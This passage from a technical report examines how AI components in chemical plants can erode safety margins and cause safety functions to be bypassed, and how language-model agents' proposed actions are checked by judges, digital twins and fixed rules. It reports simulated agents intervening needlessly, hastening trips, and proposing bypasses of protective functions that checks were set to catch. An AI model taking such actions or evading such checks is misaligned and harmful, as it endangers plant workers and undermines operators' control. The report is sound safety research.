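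Everyone at Moerdijk believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated them. A model trained on a clean heat exchanger goes out of date in the same way when the exchanger fouls.

Neglect and production pressure can disable safeguards without any single decision to do so. According to Leveson, deferred maintenance had left alarms and level sensors not working before the explosion at the Texas City refinery. Another issue of AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* describes a site where staff kept a high-pressure interlock in bypass and disabled relief valves that had leaked after opening. The process material tended to solidify if it stopped moving, so staff had a practical reason to avoid shutdowns. When part of the power failed, the pressure rose to a dangerous level.

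The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* (2015) covers 325 French accidents up to the end of 2012 that were caused or worsened by the processing part of an automated system, including the people supervising it, or by the lack of such a system. Control functions played a part in 80% of the cases and safety functions in 25%. Over half of the accidents happened outside normal operation, in phases such as maintenance and restarts, when plants also have the most reason to use bypasses. The ministry's database records accidents but not hours of operation, so it cannot show how often a bypass leads to harm.

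### Six ways an AI component could cause a bypass

The routes below are engineering errors. They can occur without an attacker or an AI component that has the goal of bypassing a safeguard. The evidence for each comes from conventional plants, so applying it to AI is an inference from engineering principles.

| Route | Authority the AI component needs | Evidence from outside plant AI |
|---|---|---|
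| It changes a trip setting, safety logic or bypass status | Write access to engineering or operator functions | Field: regulators look for uncontrolled changes to settings |
| It writes control code that lacks an interlock | None in the plant, because an engineer loads the code | Field: accidents traced to missing requirements |
| Its estimate replaces a measurement in a safety function | A connection into the safety logic | Recorded data and simulation: drift in estimates, but not in a working trip |
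| It suppresses or re-ranks alarms | Control of the alarm display | Field: industry limits on how many alarms an operator can handle |
| Its advice leads people to skip a manual check | Advice only | Field: accidents involving over-reliance on conventional automation |
| Its false trips lead staff to disable a safeguard | Power to trip equipment | Field: staff disabling safeguards to keep production going |

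**Trip settings and logic.** An integration mistake as simple as a wrong address could cause an optimiser's new setpoint to overwrite a trip setting. HSE's inspectors already look for control systems in which staff can change alarm or trip settings without management of change, the formal review of alterations that affect safety. Software with the same access could make the same changes faster. CISA and its partner agencies expect suppliers to sell more devices with AI features for "engineering and modifying control". Where AI actively updates control logic, the agencies advise building in points at which a person must step in.

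AI-written control code can bypass a safety function by leaving out an interlock. In software, an interlock is a condition attached to a command. At Bayer, it amounted to "feed residue only if the solvent is in and warm enough". If an engineer asked a language model to write the feed sequence and the model left that condition out, the code would still work in every normal start-up. The omission would show only when somebody tried to feed an empty vessel, so a tester has to try the forbidden action as well as the permitted ones.

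Comparing the code with a list of required interlocks will catch a missing interlock if the list is complete. The omission is harder to catch when the engineer never mentioned the interlock, perhaps because it existed only in an old program or drawing. The model can then follow its instructions exactly and still omit the interlock, and tests written from the same instructions will pass. Leveson argues that most losses involving software come from such errors in the requirements, with the software doing what its developers intended.

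Expert reviews can miss requirements too. Leveson reports that a qualified team studied a fertiliser plant's carbon dioxide removal system with HAZOP, the standard method of looking for hazardous deviations, and produced 436 actions. The team still missed the need to cut off a seal-gas supply valve when one unit tripped, and that gap contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson developed a competing method, but this example doesn't depend on that method being better. A language model familiar with similar equipment might spot a missing interlock, which would make it a useful extra reviewer as long as nobody treated it as the only one.

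An AI component can bypass a safety function when its estimate replaces a measurement. Suppose a reactor must trip when its wall reaches 150 °C, and a model estimates the wall temperature from coolant readings. Deposits build up until the wall is 10 °C hotter than the estimate. The trip now acts only when the wall is actually at 160 °C, so an upset that peaks at 155 °C does not trip the reactor. A decision-tree model trained only on records of normal operation below 140 °C could be worse, because its estimate can never reach 150 °C and the trip can never act.

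A model can do similar damage if engineers let it reject readings that look like sensor faults, because a real emergency may also produce readings unlike anything in the training data. The agencies write that, as plants gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to detecting more sophisticated faults. They do not say whether this includes trips. If it does, a trip that an engineer can test at one known temperature would instead have a limit that depends on a model.

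A model that put important alarms first could improve safety when operators receive too many. Under industry guidance quoted by HSE, fewer than one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in steady operation, and more than 100 in the ten minutes after a major upset is definitely excessive. But a model trained on operators' past responses would rank an alarm low if they had acknowledged it hundreds of times without acting, even if the next one was real. It would also have the fewest examples of the rarest alarms to learn from. Under HSE's guidance, an alarm credited with reducing risk by more than a factor of ten should be separate from the process control system and stay in view for as long as it is active. A ranking model should therefore have no control over it.

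An AI component can lead operators to skip checks even if it has no access to the plant's controls. An operator who used to walk to a tank and read its level gauge may stop when a screen shows an estimate that looks reliable. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. The check helps only if it uses a source the model does not, because reading the transmitter that feeds the model would repeat any error in the transmitter.

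**False trips.** Suppose an AI fault detector can shut down a compressor, real faults occur once in five years, and false trips occur once a month. Staff will see 60 false trips for every real one. People may disable protection that keeps interrupting production, as they did at the site with the disabled relief valves. According to AIChE's *Safety Minute* (2020), employees intentionally disable one-third of machinery safety devices, although its example is a loader's seat-belt switch rather than a process trip. The danger is greatest if the detector shares an override with older protection, because staff who switch off the detector then switch off the older protection too.

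### Two hard cases

Suppose an optimiser controls a column that has an alarm at 10 bar and a trip at 12 bar. In an upset, the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute, so the operator has 20 minutes between the alarm and the trip. If the optimiser runs the column at 11.5 bar because that is more profitable, the same upset reaches the trip in 5 minutes. The trip still works, so nobody has bypassed it, but the plant will need it more often.

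At 11.5 bar the alarm is on all the time, and staff may raise its setting to 11.6 bar to stop the noise. The operator would then have four minutes to respond instead of 20. If the risk assessment relied on that response, the new alarm setting is a bypass, and the optimiser has caused it even though it controls only one setpoint. A review of the optimiser that covered only the trip would miss the bypass.

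The other case is an operator who approves every recommendation. If the plant relies on the operator to catch bad advice, approval is a safety function, and an operator who never checks the recommendations has bypassed it. However, approving everything does not prove that the operator isn't checking. An operator who receives a recommendation every 15 minutes, around the clock, gets 2,880 in 30 days. If one in 200 is unsafe, the operator should have refused about 14 of them, so a month without refusals is alarming. But a careful operator would produce the same record if only one in 100,000 were unsafe.

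The plant can test whether operators catch bad AI recommendations by including recommendations known to be bad in simulator exercises and counting how many the operators reject. HSE already expects a company that takes credit for an operator's response to an alarm to test that response, and the same reasoning applies to an operator's approval of AI recommendations.

### "The safety system is independent, so AI cannot bypass it"

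This is the natural reply to most of the six routes, and it has real force. A controller that only writes setpoints cannot stop a properly separate trip from acting, however badly its model has drifted. To rule out every bypass, however, the argument needs five premises:

1. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves.
2. No command from the control network can change what the safety system does.
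3. Nobody relies on AI to design, program or maintain the safety system.
4. People treat alarms, checks and bypasses the same way whether or not the AI is there.
5. Every safety function that the plant relies on is inside the safety system.

Safety functions do not always run on equipment separate from the process control system. In August 1997, a false signal that a compressor had stopped closed a valve at a French ammonia plant. A vessel filled up, and liquid ammonia escaped and poisoned workers. The French Ministry of Ecology records that the safety system depended on the process control system. The plant later replaced the faulty signal path with a safety mechanism independent of the process controller. In the ministry's survey, the shares of accidents involving control functions and safety functions add up to 105% because some controllers handled both, so at least one accident in twenty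 involved both.

The second premise often fails because of bypasses themselves. An operator usually needs some way to request one, and Kenexis describes four common arrangements:

- A key switch for each sensor, wired directly to the safety system. This is the most robust, but it is expensive and takes up a lot of space.
- A software switch on the ordinary control system, which works only while someone has also turned a wired "bypass enable" key.
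- A software switch with an exchange of confirmations between the two systems.
- A separate operator screen for the safety system, which still needs either the key or the exchange of confirmations.

Kenexis calls the arrangement with a software switch and an enable key quite common. The key stops a faulty message from causing a bypass only if someone turns it back afterwards, and Kenexis warns that it could stay in the enable position far too much of the time. The exchange of confirmations protects against a garbled message, but less well against a well-formed request that should never have been made, which an AI component with an operator's permissions could send. IEC 61511 requires designers to allow for credible failures of the control system's operator screens when these also serve the safety system. If AI can act through those screens, designers should count its mistakes among those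 failures.

An AI component can introduce the same error into the control and safety systems even when no cable connects them, because people may apply its output to both. If engineers use the same language model to write the control code and the safety logic, both may contain the same misunderstanding of the process. If maintenance staff follow a predictive-maintenance model's recommendation to postpone calibration of both the control transmitter and the trip transmitter, the two could drift the same way.

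Staff behaviour is the hardest cause of bypassing to prevent by design. Bayer had an interlock, but staff had become used to working without it. An AI controller with a good record could strengthen that habit, because a long run without trouble makes safeguards look less necessary.

Part of a plant's protection normally lies outside the safety instrumented system. HSE notes that alarms typically run in the process control system and do not have to meet the same requirements. Companies also use instrumented functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less, and HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* sets out expectations for them. If one of these runs in the ordinary control system, an AI component with write access there may be able to disable it without accessing the safety instrumented system.

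Separation protects a trip from an AI component's errors in running the process, provided the trip has its own equipment and the AI component cannot request a bypass. It does not protect against errors in the trip's design or against people switching the trip off.

### How far do operators rely on automation?

An operator who relies too much on automation may miss a problem because the automation did not report it, or may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. The nine agencies warn about the first error. They also warn that staff who seldom run equipment by hand gradually lose the skill they need to take over when the AI component fails.

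*Risk Perception in Complex Systems* (Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan, 2025) looked for such patterns in 30 accident investigations by the CSB and 30 by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The CSB cases came from industrial plants with conventional automation. The transport cases involved partly or fully self-driving vehicles that used AI to interpret their surroundings. The researchers extracted the details with a tool based on GPT-4o and checked them against the reports.

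| Main type of failure | Industrial plants | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Human error in a procedure or operation | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Over-reliance on automation | 6 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Passive monitoring, from fatigue or disengagement | 5 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Confusion about what the automation was doing | 4 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Late or missed maintenance or inspection | 7 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

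Over-reliance and passive monitoring account for 11 of the plant accidents and 20 of the vehicle accidents. The difference is consistent with people paying less attention as automation takes over more of the task, but drivers and plant operators differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this. The result also depends on the categories, because each accident was assigned to one of five types, four of which describe what people did or failed to do. An accident like Moerdijk, with several causes and a badly designed safeguard, would fit none of them well.

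People intervened with full success in only two of the 30 plant accidents. This is not strong evidence against relying on operators, because successful interventions often prevent the accident that the CSB would have investigated. For the same reason, accident reports cannot be used to measure how often operators catch automation's mistakes. That requires an experiment in which operators receive some advice that the experimenters know to be wrong.

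The ENEOS operators noticed unfamiliar moves by their learned controller and telephoned to ask whether they could stop it. They already had a control they could use to stop it without asking, and in a fast upset the call would take up time they needed.

### Has an AI component caused a bypass in a real plant?

None of the 30 plant accidents that Wen and colleagues examined involved AI, but this is limited reassurance. The accidents come from final reports by the CSB, which investigates serious chemical accidents in the United States. These reports appeared between September 2017 and May 2025, often well after the accidents, so plants that recently adopted learned controllers or language models would rarely be included. The agencies that paired drift with bypasses cited no incident either.

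An AI-caused bypass could also be hard to recognise. In several of the six routes, a person takes the last step by loading the code, skipping the check or switching off the trip, and an investigator might record only that step. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI component's actions under an identity separate from those of users and ordinary machines. These logs would show which settings the component had changed. To trace a skipped check to bad advice from the AI, investigators would also need a record of what the operator saw on screen.

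## How do drift and bypass combine, and how much risk do they add?

Engineers have to calculate the added risk because there are no recorded cases of AI-caused bypasses to count. Drift can make a plant need its safety functions more often, and a bypass makes a function less likely to act when needed. The accident rate is how often a safety function is needed multiplied by the probability that it fails to act, so if drift makes the need ten times as frequent and bypasses make failure twenty times as likely, accidents become two hundred times as frequent. The two worked examples below use invented numbers.

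### How drift uses up a safety margin

A controller uses a soft sensor's estimate to hold a reactor at 170 °C, and a separate sensor trips the reactor at 180 °C. The real temperature varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 °C. While the estimate is right, the trip limit is five standard deviations above the average. If the temperature is normally distributed, about 3 readings in 10 million exceed the limit.

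The soft sensor then drifts until it reads 4 °C low. The controller adds heat to bring the estimate back up to 170 °C, so the real average rises to 174 °C. The trip limit is now only three standard deviations above that average, and about 1.4 readings in 1,000 exceed it. The last column of the table assumes one independent reading an hour.

| Estimate reads low by | Real average | Chance that a reading passes 180 °C | How often this happens |
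|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 170 °C | 3 in 10 million | Once in 400 years |
| 1 °C | 171 °C | 3 in 1 million | Once in 34 years |
| 2 °C | 172 °C | 3 in 100,000 | Once in 3.6 years |
| 3 °C | 173 °C | 2 in 10,000 | Twice a year |
| 4 °C | 174 °C | 1.4 in 1,000 | 12 times a year |

The operator's screen shows 170 °C in every row.

The size of the increase depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, which makes large deviations extremely rare. Upsets in real plants produce more large deviations than a normal distribution predicts. Under a Laplace distribution, which has the same standard deviation but fatter tails, the chance rises from about 4 in 10,000 to 7 in 1,000, a 17-fold increase compared with about 4,700-fold under the normal distribution. Under both distributions, a few degrees of drift can make trips much more frequent, but neither calculation should be used to predict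 how many trips a real plant will have.

### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers usually use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to turn a change in demands into an accident rate. It applies the multiplication from the distillation column example to one initiating failure and one kind of accident at a time. A layer counts only if engineers designed it for that hazard and it is independent of the initiating failure and the other layers. For it to count, staff must also test it, document it and control changes to it.

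IEC 61511 limits how much a team may claim for ordinary control, as Ed Marszal explains in a podcast. Marszal runs Kenexis and has long served on a committee that works on the standard. When a control failure starts the scenario, the team must assume a failure rate no lower than the minimum in HSE's guidance, which most companies round to 0.1 a year. When the control system serves as a protective layer, the team may claim that it reduces risk by a factor of ten at most. A scenario may include no more than two items that run through the control system.

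Kenexis illustrates the last rule with a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If a control loop fails and the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system may also run the high-temperature alarm and a function that turns the flame down. The failed loop already counts as one item, so the team may take credit for the alarm or the flame function, but not both.

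Engineers regularly complain that 0.1 dangerous failures a year per loop is too pessimistic, and Marszal agrees, since a small plant with 100 loops would have ten a year. He still defends the figure because people can put a loop into manual, or change it, without going through management of change. A company that wants to claim a lower rate has to design the loop as a safety-critical controller and show that it meets the standard. Some published analyses use lower figures. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), a study of how people and AI share control, lists a failure probability of 0.01 for a control loop among its typical values for protective layers, a tenth of what the standard allows.

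These limits also apply to a learned controller in the ordinary control system. They stop a company from assuming that the controller is very reliable, but they are not evidence that it achieves even 0.1 failures a year. If a drifting model causes four upsets a year, an analysis based on 0.1 underestimates demands by a factor of 40. exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* argues more generally that plants cannot check a safety function's predicted demand rate before they start operating, and that if the real rate is higher, accidents can exceed the tolerable frequency by nearly ten times even though the safety function meets its design target.

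### What a bypass adds

Let p be the chance that a trip fails while it is in service, and q the chance that someone has bypassed it when the plant needs it. A bypassed trip always fails, so

effective probability of failure on demand = p(1 − q) + q

accident frequency = demand rate × effective probability of failure on demand

Take a trip with p = 0.01 and no other layers behind it.

| Demands a year | q | Accidents a year | Roughly one accident in |
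|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 years |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 5 years |

The last two rows can describe plants with the same number of bypass hours. Suppose staff bypass the trip for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If bypasses and demands are independent, q is 0.01. Now suppose the plant has trouble for 5% of the year, and all the bypasses and demands fall in those periods. The trip is then off for a fifth of the time when the plant might need it, so q is 0.2. An audit that only added up bypass hours would rate the two plants equally, although one has ten times as many accidents.

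Reliability theory gives some support for including bypasses in this way. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, note that the probability of failure on demand can be defined as the fraction of time a function is unavailable, and may include known downtime if the plant keeps running. In practice, the calculation often omits human error. *SIL 3 SIL 2 and Unicorns* (2019) criticises the standards for excluding specific human errors in operation and maintenance from the calculation that verifies a safety integrity level. A trip can therefore pass verification with p = 0.01 even though staff habits make the real figure 0.2.

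The multiplication also assumes that demands are rare. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* says that safeguards are typically meant to face a real demand less than once a year, and that a higher rate may indicate a problem with the process design. *High/Continuous Demand Hazardous Scenarios in LOPA* (2016) explains that standards switch to a different measure of reliability above about one demand a year. The method's limit is therefore about one demand a year, and the reactor example has 12.

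Suppose that a trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and technicians test it every year. A fault stays hidden for six months on average, so the trip is out of action 1% of the time. If staff repair the trip after each accident, each fault can cause at most one accident. Hidden faults arise 0.02 times a year, so they cannot cause more than 0.02 accidents a year. Multiplying the 1% by 12 demands a year gives 0.12 accidents a year, which is six times that limit.

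### When layers share a cause

Layers that share a part fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Suppose an alarm fails with probability 0.1 and a trip with probability 0.01. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.001. But suppose half of the trip's failures come from a sensor that also feeds the alarm. Those failures, which engineers call common-cause failures, disable both layers with probability 0.005. The alarm also fails in about a tenth of the trip's other failures, which adds 0.0005. The total is about 0.0055, more than five times the independent figure.

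HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes an incident at a fuel-handling site, where a unit that recovered petrol vapour relied on the basic process control system for overfill protection. When the control system failed, it left the inlet and outlet valves open and disabled the overfill protection. Petrol flowed through the unit and out of its air stack. The emergency shutdown and overheating protection relied on the same control system, so counting these protections as separate layers would have been wrong, however reliable each seemed.

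Drift can act as a common cause in the reactor example. Suppose the soft sensor also feeds an alarm set at 175 °C, and an upset raises the temperature by 0.25 °C a minute. With a correct estimate, the operator has 20 minutes between the alarm and the trip. If the estimate reads 4 °C low, the alarm sounds at a real 179 °C, which leaves 4 minutes. The same error therefore makes demands more frequent and removes most of the operator's time to respond. A LOPA done before the drift would still credit the operator's response with a tenfold risk reduction.

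In Chemical Processing's *When the Process Hazard Is the Network*, the security consultant Denrich Sananda warns that layers that look independent on a piping and instrumentation diagram may share a digital pathway. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) uses the joint probability that the control and safety systems fail together, from physical faults or cyberattacks, instead of multiplying their separate failure probabilities. Bypass equipment can also be a common cause of failure, since one switch may disable several devices.

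According to Kenexis, detailed analysis shows that two control-system functions that share only a processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not by a factor of 1,000. Instruments alone may have to reduce a risk by a factor of 10,000, for example on a hydrocracking reactor in a refinery. In that case, Kenexis says, IEC 61511 requires engineers to look again for protection that does not rely on instruments, check for common causes of failure and, as a last resort, calculate the effect of those causes. Engineers often do this calculation with a fault tree, a diagram that traces how combinations of component failures lead to an accident.

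Simulations of AI control can miss common-cause failures. In *OperAItor* (2026), AI agents operate a simulated chemical plant whose interlocks read its true state, so a faulty sensor can mislead the agents without affecting the interlocks. This is a fair model of fully separate protection, but a poor guide to a plant where the agents and interlocks share a sensor.

### From a drifting estimate to a disabled trip

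Drift could also lead staff to bypass the trip. When the real temperature reaches 180 °C and the reactor trips, the drifted soft sensor shows 176 °C. Staff who trust the soft sensor will think that the trip sensor reads high and that the shutdown was false. After several such shutdowns, somebody may bypass the trip to keep production going, and the reactor will no longer shut down when it passes 180 °C. The bypass can also let the drift continue, because the shutdowns might eventually have prompted an engineer to check the soft sensor.

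The evidence is weakest for the first step, in which drift leads to more trips. Mallick and colleagues showed in simulation that a mismatched model can degrade control, but they did not count trips in a working plant.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) did count trips, but its tests included no drift. Language models supervised a simulated chemical plant by adjusting setpoints, switching on prepared control loops and starting set procedures. In 60 of the 156 runs, the basic control loops could have handled the disturbance alone, and the models intervened needlessly in 40 of those 60. Three of the 156 runs ended in a trip, including one in which the basic loops would have been enough.

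The models forecast with an exact simulator of the plant, so an outdated process model did not cause these mistakes. However, in another 60 runs with disturbances that always tripped the plant under the basic loops, the language models prevented a trip in 59. A full set of conventional advanced controls prevented every trip. Whether an AI component raises or lowers the demand rate therefore depends partly on what it replaces.

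Evidence that frequent trips lead to bypasses comes from working plants that don't use AI. *Visual Aid to Reduce Spurious Trips and Nuisance Alarms* (2013) reports that staff cannot operate some processes without bypassing many interlocks, which it attributes to safety studies that encourage extra trips and alarms with little thought for how the plant will run. It also reports that many of the bypasses stay on longer than necessary.

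A German survey suggests that bypasses are more common when equipment is having problems. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports answers that Germany's statutory accident insurers collected from 839 people, mostly workplace safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, respondents estimated that people defeat safeguards on 27% of machines, and on 22% in the chemical industry. When asked which tasks most often lead to this, 63% named troubleshooting and clearing faults. The estimated share was 33% where managers tolerated the practice and 23% where they did not.

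The survey covers machine guards rather than process trips, and its figures are estimates from people who chose to respond. It supports the idea that q is higher than the average share of time on bypass, but it cannot show that q is 0.2 in any plant. A plant could estimate q directly by comparing its override logs with the times of real demands. *Inhibits and Overrides* (2011), a master's thesis, used such logs from installations run by the Norwegian oil company Statoil to look for long-lasting overrides, redundant signals overridden at the same time, and periods of high activity.

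There is already evidence that a bypass can lead to an accident, since the explosion at Bayer's pesticide plant happened after an interlock was overridden. But no one has proven that drift has ever led to a bypass and then an accident.

Staff can stop the sequence before the first trip by comparing the protective system's measurement with the control system's, as HSE recommends. In the reactor example, the two would differ by 4 °C. The comparison does not show which measurement is wrong, so staff need a third measurement before they decide that a shutdown was false.

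### Is the arithmetic worth anything without failure rates?

A sceptic can object that nobody has trustworthy failure rates for learned controllers, so these calculations make guesses look precise. Engineers estimate a valve's failure rate from the records of many similar valves. But a learned controller is fitted to one plant and its errors depend on conditions there. Its failure rate also changes as it drifts, and an update can make its earlier record irrelevant.

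The conventional figures are rough too. Chastain, Garland and Moock (2022), in *Specific Is Better Than General*, write that the committee behind the industry's main guidance on LOPA often set values by consensus because so few failure data had been published. Bridges (2022), in *Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed*, describes a layer's probability of failure as an order-of-magnitude estimate with a large uncertainty. Still, committees set the conventional values after decades of experience with similar equipment, and learned controllers have no comparable history.

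A better reply is to work backwards from the risk that the company can tolerate. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses fault trees to divide an acceptable risk for the whole system into limits for its parts, including the learned ones. Engineers can also assume that the controller is poor and work out how much the other layers must reduce the risk, which is safe but expensive. If a learned controller caused one demand a year on the distillation column, the safety instrumented system would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100. That would require SIL 3, which Kenexis tries to avoid.

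Operating experience could replace the assumption, but only slowly. If a controller has caused no demands in T years and its failure rate is constant, the rate is below about 3/T a year with 95% confidence. ENEOS reported that its controller had run for about four years without model-related problems. Even if the controller caused no demands on the trips in that time, this would only show that the rate is below about 0.75 a year. Showing that it is below 0.1 a year would take 30 years without a demand, and drift makes it less likely that the rate would stay constant.

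*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, presents a cautious statistical method that combines operating experience with other evidence and can allow for a change in the failure rate. It warns against judging safety by extending past trends or by counting how often a human driver takes over. Likewise, a fall in the number of operator takeovers at a plant does not prove that its controller is safe.

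Operating experience can show that an assumed demand rate is too low much faster than it can confirm that the rate is right. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more demands in the first year would be about 1 in 200, so a plant that has two should stop relying on the assumed rate. AIChE notes that IEC 61511 already requires companies to compare a safety system's actual performance with its expected performance, and that plants can use stored operating data to do so. Engineers can make this check without knowing why the learned controller fails.

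## Can an AI agent's actions be checked before they reach the plant?

Counting real demands identifies a poor controller only after it has pushed the plant towards its limits. When a language-model agent supervises a plant, its actions are usually minutes apart, which leaves time to check each one before it reaches the plant. In simulation, these checks have stopped some harmful actions, but they have also passed actions that each looked harmless and together tripped the plant. Most of the tests gave the checker an exact copy of the plant, so they provide little evidence about drift.

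### Propose, check, execute

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the language model never sends commands directly to the plant. The model receives the plant's state, the suspected fault and relevant plant documents, and proposes an action in a fixed format. Software outside the model checks the proposal, and the control system carries it out if it passes. If it fails, the software returns the reason and the model tries again. After a set number of failures, a conventional fallback takes over.

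The check can take three forms. The easiest to set up is a judge, a second call to a language model to read the agent's proposal and approve or reject it. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) warns that a judge built on the same model as the agent is not truly independent, and treats the judge's verdict as evidence for a human reviewer. If the agent and the judge make the same error about how a valve affects a tank's level, the judge will approve the mistake.

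A digital twin, a simulator that mirrors the plant's current state, can test a proposed action by applying it and running the simulation forward, perhaps by 30 minutes. This can catch an action that the plant's rules allow but its equipment cannot carry out, such as a temperature setpoint that the cooling system cannot reach. This test takes longer than the other checks and depends on the simulator being accurate.

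Fixed rules can check an agent's proposed action against written requirements, for example that a pump exists, that the agent is allowed to start it and that the required procedure has been followed. The rules run almost instantly and always give the same answer for the same proposal, but they do not predict how the plant will respond.

### A correct diagnosis can lead to a forbidden action

Tests of industrial language models often measure whether the model can name the fault. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADMITBench* that evaluators should judge the proposed action separately. A model may identify that a reactor has lost cooling, then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading, exceeds the model's authority or comes too late. A model that cannot identify the fault may still be right to ask for a reading to be verified, keep the plant in its current state or call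 a person, and ADMITBench accepts all three as valid answers.

The framework puts each proposed action through five gates. The failures in the table are illustrations.

| Gate | What it checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and fits the plant's safety case | The action names a pump that does not exist |
| T1 | The evidence is available, valid and current | The agent cites a reading that the plant never recorded |
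| T2 | The agent has understood the relevant hazard | It treats a draining tank as a purity problem |
| T3 | The agent has the authority and has followed the procedure | It changes a setpoint without a required check |
| T4 | The predicted consequences are acceptable | The simulated pressure crosses a trip limit |

An action that fails any gate gets no score. Actions that pass get a weighted score, in which authority and procedure count for 20%. Without the gates, an otherwise perfect action that the agent had no authority to take could score 0.8 out of 1.

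ADMITBench also defines three levels of authority, similar to the advice, supervised change and autonomous change described earlier. Poor evidence can reduce an agent's authority, but a claim of need in the model's output cannot increase it. In one test case on a distillation column, the agent has to escalate because it lacks the authority to act directly.

The August 2026 release contains a method but no results for any model. It covers one reactor and one column, and the project team wrote both plant profiles itself. Misra and colleagues stress that a pass is not a safety certificate, since it shows only that one action met the rules in one profile. The gates cannot enforce an interlock that the profile's engineers forgot to include, a limit that also applies to AI-written control code.

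### OperAItor's comparison of the checks

*OperAItor*, by Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London, compares all three kinds of check on one simulated plant. They also helped write ADMITBench, and their fixed rules come from the same framework, so the comparison is not an independent test of those rules.

The plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies the acetone in a distillation column. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 safety functions. The agents could change setpoints and the production rate, start standby pumps, and request emergency cooling or the release of gas from the reactor. They could not write to valves directly, change trip limits or bypass the safety functions.

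Ten of the 20 scenarios had a single fault, such as a failed pump or a pressure sensor that read low. The other ten combined two or three faults. If the faults would eventually stop the plant, they lasted at least ten minutes past that point, so an agent could not succeed by waiting.

Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. A stop usually meant that a safety function had acted as designed. The results therefore show lost production and demands on the safety system, but provide little information about accidents.

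Vyas and Mercangöz tested four models in five setups: no check, a judge, a digital twin, fixed rules (gates T0 to T3), and fixed rules followed by a simulation (T0 to T4). The judge was a second call to the same model, and both simulations looked 30 minutes ahead. An agent could make up to four proposals per decision. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop.

| Model | No check | Judge | Digital twin | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
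|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The first three models cut the stops from 18 to between 5 and 8 with checks, and to 7 each without them. Most of the benefit therefore came from having an agent that could, for example, start a standby pump.

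The checks could not have improved much on this. Most configurations failed in the same seven scenarios, which involved a loss of cooling in the column's condenser or a leak from the reflux drum, the tank that collects the condensed liquid. For the four scenarios with a cooling loss, an offline analysis tried each candidate action separately and found none that kept the plant within its limits, so the right response was to escalate. The analysis did not test sequences of actions, which might still have worked.

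Fixed rules greatly helped only one model in the first four rows, Llama 3.2 3B, and perhaps not by blocking bad actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked model did nothing, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The rules require the agent to fill in a structured record of evidence, hazards and procedures, which may have prompted it to act. The study cannot separate this effect from that of the checking itself, and the configurations with rules may also have used a different planning step.

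### Where the checks helped, and what they cost

The checks made more difference in the last row of the table, where GPT-5 nano could act again every five minutes for as long as the fault persisted. In one of these scenarios, the reactor's hydrogen vent lost most of its capacity. The unchecked agent repeatedly cut production and moved the pressure setpoint until the column's drum ran low and the plant stopped, by which time the original fault had ended. The judge did not prevent this, but the digital twin selected actions that kept the plant running.

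In another scenario, the drum was leaking, and the unchecked agent made it drain faster by lowering the level setpoint. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened. An unchecked agent can therefore cause a demand on the safety system sooner than the fault alone would.

Rejection counts are a poor measure of a check's value. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, the twin accepted the first proposal only 3% of the time, because the test was full recovery, with the best partial remedy used if no proposal achieved it. The fixed rules often rejected proposals for faulty paperwork, such as procedure steps in the wrong order or evidence missing from the plant's records.

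Vyas and Mercangöz also tried the rules on 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals, one per scenario. The rules blocked 12, including four attempts to bypass a protective function. This was a demonstration and does not estimate how often the rules would work in service.

Checking was cheap but slow. All 100 runs of GPT-5 nano in the first row cost $1.58 in model fees. Its average decision took 8 seconds without a check, 20 with the judge, 28 with the rules, 99 with rules and simulation, and 118 with the twin. Mistral 7B, running on a local graphics processor, took 405 seconds with the twin. A failed reflux pump stops this plant after about 414 seconds, so Mistral's answer would have come barely in time. The study paused the simulated plant while the agents decided, so these delays had no effect on it.

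Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so a difference between five stops and seven could be due to chance. The models were also small, and the twin matched the plant exactly.

### Retries and repeated mistakes

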